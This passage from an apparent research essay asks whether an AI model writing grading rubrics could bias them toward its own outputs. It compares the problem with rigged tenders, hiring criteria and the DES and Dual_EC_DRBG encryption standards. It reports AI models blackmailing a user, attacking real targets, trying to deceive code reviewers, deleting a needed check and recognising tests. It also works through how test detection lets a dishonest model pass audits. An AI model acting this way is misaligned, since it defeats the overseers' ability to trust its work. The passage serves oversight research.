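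Comparing the author with one that has no stake in the result would be safer. Detecting the difference between 50% and 60% then takes about 388 omissions from each author. Whoever collects the omissions should identify them before seeing how the two models performed, since someone who starts from M's failures will find omissions that help M.

Even a well-designed test of this kind detects only that a rubric's errors lean in one direction, and an honest bias in knowledge can cause that too. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics consistently helped long answers, although nobody had planned it. A rubric author's ignorance could help its own outputs just as consistently.

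A checker could rule out ignorance by varying whose outputs the author believes the rubric will grade. An author that lists the warning sign when it expects to grade a rival, but omits it when it expects to grade itself, evidently knows about it. If the checker assigns the two conditions at random over many tasks, a consistent difference would be strong evidence of favoritism. It still wouldn't prove scheming, since training might have taught the author to go easy on itself, but a developer would have good reason to stop letting that author write rubrics for its own outputs. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the author might recognize the experiment.

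### Evidence about motive

Researchers have looked for signs of bad intent in other kinds of work, and many of the early results are hard to interpret. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 learned from a fictional user's emails that he planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* points out that the researchers set out to produce blackmail and tried repeatedly to get it. The article also describes a July 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, criticized many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions.

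AISI's later work is more systematic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to take part in the research, which is at least visible to the people who asked for the work. AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had more mixed results. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the model did not sabotage tasks it started from scratch, but the results differed significantly when the prompt showed it already partway toward sabotage.

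The most serious evidence comes from an accident during a routine test of hacking ability, for which AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers during the test on July 28, 2026. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and tried to deceive human reviewers into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

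AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on October 23. AISI replayed the situation with a summary of the model's earlier actions, and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall. The model often agreed that the attack would be harmful and then carried it out. It justified this by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated, and it never mistook simulated targets for real ones.

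That last finding resembles the test of omissions, because any one mistake about a target could be honest, but the mistakes consistently made it easier to continue with the task. AISI called this motivated reasoning. A rubric author that reasoned this way might find a plausible argument for every omission that helped it and never notice the pattern.

In Anthropic's analysis, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Developers should therefore be careful about applying evidence from one model to another, even when both come from the same company.

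The incident's relevance to rubrics is less clear. Mythos 5 was trying to complete the testers' task, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it favored a particular model's outputs. The incident shows that a frontier model can knowingly do something harmful to finish a task, and that its stated reasons can be a poor guide to its behavior. To sabotage a rubric, a model would also need a reason to favor certain outputs. A reward for high grades could supply one, and Anthropic said that the underlying failures were not necessarily specific to hacking.

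Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems after a third party's testing environment mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate them. Anthropic also said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the attack in AISI's test. Such monitoring may well catch malicious code, but it would give little warning of a sabotaged rubric, because a missing criterion causes no unusual data transfer and breaks no access rule.

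### Models that recognize tests

Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence when the model can detect the test. Suppose a dishonest model sabotages one in five of the rubrics it writes when it doesn't detect a test and none when it does, and testers catch every case. If it never detects tests, its chance of passing 20 tests of one rubric each is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. If it detects 90% of tests, it sabotages only 2% of the test rubrics, and its chance of passing all 20 is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%.

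If an overseer initially puts the probability that the author is dishonest at 10%, 20 clean tests could lower it to about 0.1% in the first case but only to about 7% in the second. More tests of the same kind help slowly, and not at all if the author recognizes every one.

Bad behavior is also harder to interpret when a model recognizes that it may be in a test. A model that attacks a target it believes to be imaginary has done something less serious than one that knows the target is real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI said in August it was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. In the October replays, telling Mythos 5 the truth about its target made no difference, which weakened the excuse that the model thought the target was imaginary.

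A capable author may suspect that a request for a rubric about an invented cloud system with two obvious security problems is a test. An overseer can instead audit the author's ordinary work by randomly selecting rubrics that a developer has already used and having experts check them for omissions. Because the selection happens after the rubrics are written, the author can't tell which ones will be audited, although it might still behave better overall if it knew that audits took place.

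## Human cases in which the author of the criteria had an interest in the result

People have written criteria to suit a favorite in hiring, government purchasing and encryption standards, and in some of these cases outsiders know what the author stood to gain. These cases therefore offer evidence about motive, which most of the AI studies lack. They are only an analogy, because biased evaluators, corrupt officials and intelligence agencies differ from a model in many ways, and nobody has measured how well the lessons carry over.

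### Hiring criteria that follow the candidate

In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to evaluate two applicants for the job of police chief. One was streetwise, with experience of tough neighborhoods but little formal education, and the other was well educated but had little street experience. The researchers varied which applicant was a man and which was a woman. Participants saw the same strengths in an applicant of either gender, but they changed their view of what the job required. For example, they considered education more important when the man had it. When the job was professor of women's studies, participants favored women instead.

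In a third experiment, some participants had to commit to hiring criteria before they learned the applicants' gender. The discrimination disappeared, which suggests that the shifting criteria had helped cause it and weren't only an excuse given afterwards. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) had found something similar in six studies of hiring and college admissions, where people gave more weight to whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had.

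The evaluators in these experiments could shift their criteria in favor of men without being dishonest, and those who did tended to consider themselves more objective. The same could be true of a model that favors its own outputs.

The police chief result has not held up well. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, 2020) reports a repeat of the experiment with a larger sample. Of 194 scientists who forecast the outcome, 184 expected male evaluators to favor men. Instead, male evaluators favored women by about 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had almost no preference. The applicant's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Participants who considered themselves highly objective did choose criteria that favored women, the reverse of the original result. People may therefore tend to fit criteria to whichever candidate they favor,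 but a pattern in one subgroup is weak evidence for that.

Participants who had been in a similar study before were more likely to favor women. Tierney and colleagues suspect that some men recognized the purpose of the experiment and overcorrected to avoid looking sexist. If so, tests of human bias have the same weakness as tests of models that can tell they are being tested.

The replication did not include the commitment experiment. The closest later evidence comes from Ebersole (2019). *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* asked parents and people planning to have children to judge research on whether day care is worse for children than care at home. The research used two methods, random assignment and statistical matching. Participants tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. Having to say beforehand which method was more valid removed this effect and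 made them more willing to change their minds.

Tierney and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that the bias came from what participants already believed, not from what they hoped was true. The study is good evidence that commitment reduces the influence of prior beliefs, but because there was no wishful thinking to correct, it couldn't test whether commitment restrains someone who wants a particular result. The only direct evidence here on that question is the third experiment of 2005, which also used a small sample.

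### When the author can predict the candidates

Commitment works by making people choose criteria before they know which ones will help their favorite. Suppose a rubric's author can move the gap between two outputs by $d$ points, by giving more or less weight to a feature that only one of them has. An author who has seen the outputs can always move the gap in its favorite's direction. An author who must commit first gains $d$ points if it guessed correctly which output would have the feature, and loses $d$ points if it guessed wrong. If the guess is right with probability $q$, the expected gain is

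$$qd-(1-q)d=(2q-1)\,d$$

At 50% the author gains nothing on average. At 70% it keeps 40% of the advantage it would have had after seeing the outputs, and at 90% it keeps 80%.

In the hiring experiment, the researchers decided which gender went with which credentials, so a participant who wanted to hire a man could not have known in advance whether to stress education or street experience. A rubric's author can often guess better, because it may know the habits of the evaluated models, especially its own. Hiding which models will be graded makes guessing harder, but this helps little if the author can assume its own outputs are usually among them. It is still worth requiring the author to commit to the rubric before seeing the outputs, because this removes any extra advantage it would get from seeing them.

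### Tenders written for one bidder

Many governments require this kind of commitment by law when public bodies buy things. Officials write specifications that every bid must meet, and often a formula that scores bids on price and quality. The specifications work like an all-must-pass rubric and the formula like a weighted sum. The EU's 2014 procurement directive requires buyers to publish their award criteria in advance, normally with weights, or in order of importance if weights are impossible. It also restricts specifications that name a particular brand.

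A buyer often knows the suppliers before writing the criteria. Suppose a town requires a snowplow with a blade exactly 3.2 meters wide and gives 30% of the points for a repair depot within 20 kilometers. Both criteria sound practical. But if only one dealer sells that blade and has a depot nearby, the town has chosen the winner before any bids arrive, even though it published every criterion and weight.

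A requirement can also serve a purpose that its text doesn't reveal. *Corruption red flags in public procurement* (Decarolis and Giorgiantonio, 2022) describes a case near Naples in which firms had to visit the worksite before bidding. The official they met there told a Camorra clan which firms were interested, and the clan could then pressure those firms not to bid. Making builders look at a site before they price the work is sensible, so a reviewer who read only the tender would have had no reason to object.

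Investigators have lists of warning signs for such cases. IACRC's *Potential Scheme*, part of a guide by the International Anti-Corruption Resource Center, covers rigged specifications, and several of its signs have a rough counterpart in rubrics:

| Warning sign in a tender | Possible counterpart in a rubric |
|---|---|
| The specifications are much narrower or broader than in earlier, similar tenders | The criteria are much stricter or vaguer than in earlier rubrics for similar tasks |
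| The specifications closely match the winner's product | The criteria match one model's habits, such as its usual disclaimers |
| One bidder wins many contracts | One model does well under this author's rubrics but not under other authors' |
| The winner may have written the specifications | The author, or a related model, is among the models graded |
| Losing bidders complain that the specifications suit a competitor | None, unless rival developers can read the rubric |

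Nobody seems to have tested these counterparts on rubrics. For tenders, IACRC advises investigators to interview whoever complained first, then compare the specifications with earlier ones and with the winner's catalog, and ask industry experts about technical contracts. Each step uses information from outside the document. IACRC also treats vague or incomplete specifications as a warning sign, because they can let an unqualified bidder compete.

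Under EU procurement law, if a bidder helped prepare a tender, the buyer has to stop this from distorting competition, for example by giving the other bidders the same information. The buyer can exclude the bidder if nothing else works. Developers could apply a similar rule to a model that writes rubrics for its own outputs.

### Do the procurement rules work?

Publishing information before the award seems to reduce the risk of corruption. In *Lights on the shadows of public procurement*, Bauhr, Czibik and colleagues (2020) found that transparency reduced this risk substantially, and that most of the effect came from information published before the buyer chose a winner. They attribute this to people taking part in the bidding, who can use the information to monitor the process. Open Contracting Partnership's account of the research, *Greater transparency in calls for tenders could save Europe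 billions* (2017), says it covered more than 3.5 million European contracts from 2006 to 2015. The researchers measured risk by how often a contract in a competitive market attracted only one bid. A single bid can have innocent causes, so it indicates a risk of corruption but doesn't prove it.

Publication has not stopped competition from falling. The European Court of Auditors (2023), in *Public procurement in the EU*, reported that competition for public contracts fell over the ten years to 2021, and that the share of procedures with a single bidder almost doubled. This doesn't show that the rules failed, because competition might have fallen further without them.

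The warning signs are weaker than their popularity suggests. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio tested them on 12,786 Italian roadwork contracts awarded from 2009 to 2015. They classed a contract as risky if police had ever investigated one of the winning firm's owners or top managers for corruption-related crimes, which was true of about 15% of contracts. Such an investigation doesn't prove corruption, and it may have been unrelated to the contract.

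Of the eight signs in their main analysis, only the use of a scoring formula with several criteria instead of price alone had a statistically detectable link with risky winners. The link was tiny and detectable only at the lenient 10% level. A second, partly overlapping set of contracts gave some indication that it was stronger when more of the points went to qualitative criteria. A simple model that combined the signs caught about 31% of risky contracts, and only about 23% of the contracts it flagged were risky. A more flexible model did far better, but Decarolis and Giorgiantonio note that such models tend to fit the data they learned from very well, so it might do much worse on new contracts.

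Some familiar warning signs of corruption were associated with slightly lower risk. For example, contracts awarded under special procedures for urgent work went to risky firms a little less often than other contracts did. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio think corrupt officials avoid the methods they expect the authorities to watch, and recommend limiting who knows which features are monitored. Their explanation is plausible, but the effects in the main analysis were too small to distinguish from chance. The recommendation still makes sense for rubrics, since an author that knows every check can write criteria that evade them.

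These results suggest that people checking rubrics can use warning signs to decide which rubrics to examine, but not to decide whether an author is guilty. They also give some reason to trust an author's weights on vague qualities less than its weights on things a judge can count.

The main difference between a tender and a rubric is that losing bidders complain. They know their industry, have money at stake, and know which of their strengths the criteria ignore. The fault-tree experiments found that people rarely notice what is missing from a list, but a company that makes unusually durable snowplows will notice that a tender gives no points for durability. EU rules also require buyers to tell losing bidders why they lost, and usually to wait at least ten days before signing the contract, so that the losers have time to challenge the decision.

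When a rubric grades model outputs, there is no graded party who can complain about the criteria. A developer could get some of the same benefit by showing the rubric to the makers of competing models, or to rival authors, and asking what it leaves out. This would be hard to arrange for thousands of rubrics that a company uses only in its own training.

Officials who rig a tender also risk their jobs and sometimes prison. A developer can retrain a model or stop using it, but it is unclear whether that prospect would deter a scheming model or only make it more careful. Penalties would probably have more effect on the company that supplies the model, if the company knew about the sabotage or could have prevented it.

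### Two encryption standards

Encryption standards are a better match than tenders for a rubric whose author knows more than its reviewers, because bidders usually understand a tender as well as the officials who wrote it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has helped shape several encryption standards, and its work includes protecting American communications and breaking other people's codes. It therefore had an interest in standards that only it could break.

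The NSA was involved in IBM's design of the cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES scrambles data partly by using fixed tables to replace short strings of bits with others. The standard included the tables but no explanation of how the entries were chosen. Outside cryptographers suspected that the tables hid a weakness known only to the NSA. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman also argued that the 56-bit key was too short, because a rich attacker could build a machine to try every possible key.

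In 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages with chosen differences and tracks those differences through the cipher. DES resisted it well, while versions of DES with altered tables were much weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that the team had known about the attack in 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, the team had kept its reasons secret because explaining them would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers.

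Accounts differ on how much of the tables' design came from the NSA. According to a declassified history by the agency, it worked with IBM to strengthen them but also tried to get the key shortened from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56. Each bit removed from a key halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise left 256 times fewer keys to try than 64 bits would have. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

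The tables that drew suspicion were sound. The real problem was the key length, whose weakness any reader could calculate. Clearing an author of one suspicion is weak evidence about its other choices. A rubric could likewise contain an odd criterion that turns out to be valuable and an ordinary-looking weight that does the damage.

The second standard concerned random numbers, which encryption software needs for its keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four random number generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It relied on two fixed constants, and the standard contained no explanation of their origin.

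At a conference in August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that someone could choose the two constants together with a secret number linking them. Anyone who knew that number could predict all of the generator's later output from a small amount of it. They did not accuse the NSA of doing this, and nobody could check whether it had, because working out the secret number from the constants alone is practically impossible.

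NIST kept the generator even though it was also far slower than the alternatives. In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described the NSA's efforts to weaken encryption standards and pointed to this one. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator and removed it from the standard in 2014. Many cryptographers believe the NSA held the secret number, but there is still no public proof that it did.

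### How outsiders told the two apart

For years the two cases looked much the same, because in each an expert author with a possible motive had chosen numbers without explaining them. Treating unexplained choices as proof of bad faith would have meant rejecting tables that made DES stronger, but anyone who trusted the NSA because those tables turned out well would have accepted Dual_EC_DRBG.

Outsiders could eventually compare the tables the author chose for DES with alternatives, which did worse against a known attack. A checker can test a rubric in a similar way by rescoring the same labeled outputs with equal weights or with another author's weights. If scores from the original weights agree better with the labels, there is some reason to trust those weights. If the scores agree no better but place one model above the others, the author should have to explain the weights.

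Outsiders couldn't prove that anyone had misused the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, but they could show how someone might. It would have been easy to rule this out by generating the constants with a public random procedure, which leaves no opportunity to plant a secret. The standard described such a procedure for users who wanted their own constants, but products had to use the official ones to get government certification. An author who has no good reason for leaving open an opportunity to cheat deserves less trust, even if nobody can prove bad intent. NIST could have withdrawn the generator on those grounds in 2007 and avoided six years of risk.

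Time helped the reviewers in both cases, because the texts stayed fixed and public while academic cryptographers gradually learned what the NSA had known. They took 13 years to publish the attack that DES was designed to resist. A developer may discard a rubric after a few weeks, and by then an even more capable model may be writing the next one. The developer could at least keep old rubrics and outputs so that later trusted models can examine them.

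Cryptographers also have a much clearer definition of failure than rubric reviewers do. A skeptic anywhere can repeat an attack and check whether it recovers the key. Deciding whether a rubric should have included a criterion often takes judgment, and experts may still disagree even once they understand the subject as well as the author does.

### A public reason for each choice

Cipher designers now often take their constants from a source that anyone can check. The constants in SHA-256, a widely used standard for fingerprinting data, come from the square roots and cube roots of the first prime numbers. Cryptographers call such constants nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers.

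The practice is less secure than it sounds, because a designer can try many respectable sources and publish only the one that gives a result that suits them. *How to Manipulate Curve Standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015) found that rules resembling those behind one real set of encryption standards would leave a dishonest designer enough freedom to find a weakness that occurs in only one in a million cases.

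The same calculation applies to weights. If a share $p$ of the possible choices would serve the author's hidden purpose, and the author can think of $N$ independent choices that it could defend, the chance that at least one of them serves the purpose is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If one choice in 20 is useful, an author with five defensible options has a 23% chance of finding a useful one, and an author with 50 has a 92% chance. Models are good at producing defensible explanations, as Opus did when it deleted a check that turned out to be needed. A reason therefore gives more protection when someone else has already limited the options. For instance, a developer could make equal weights the default and allow exceptions only when a published guideline or a set of labeled outputs supports them.

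An omitted criterion raises another difficulty, because the rubric has no line where the author could justify the omission. A reviewer can instead check the rubric against a source document and ask the author to explain why no criterion covers each important fact that was left out. For the discharge letter, the author would have to explain in writing why an output need not tell the patient to stop taking ibuprofen, and a pharmacist could judge that explanation.
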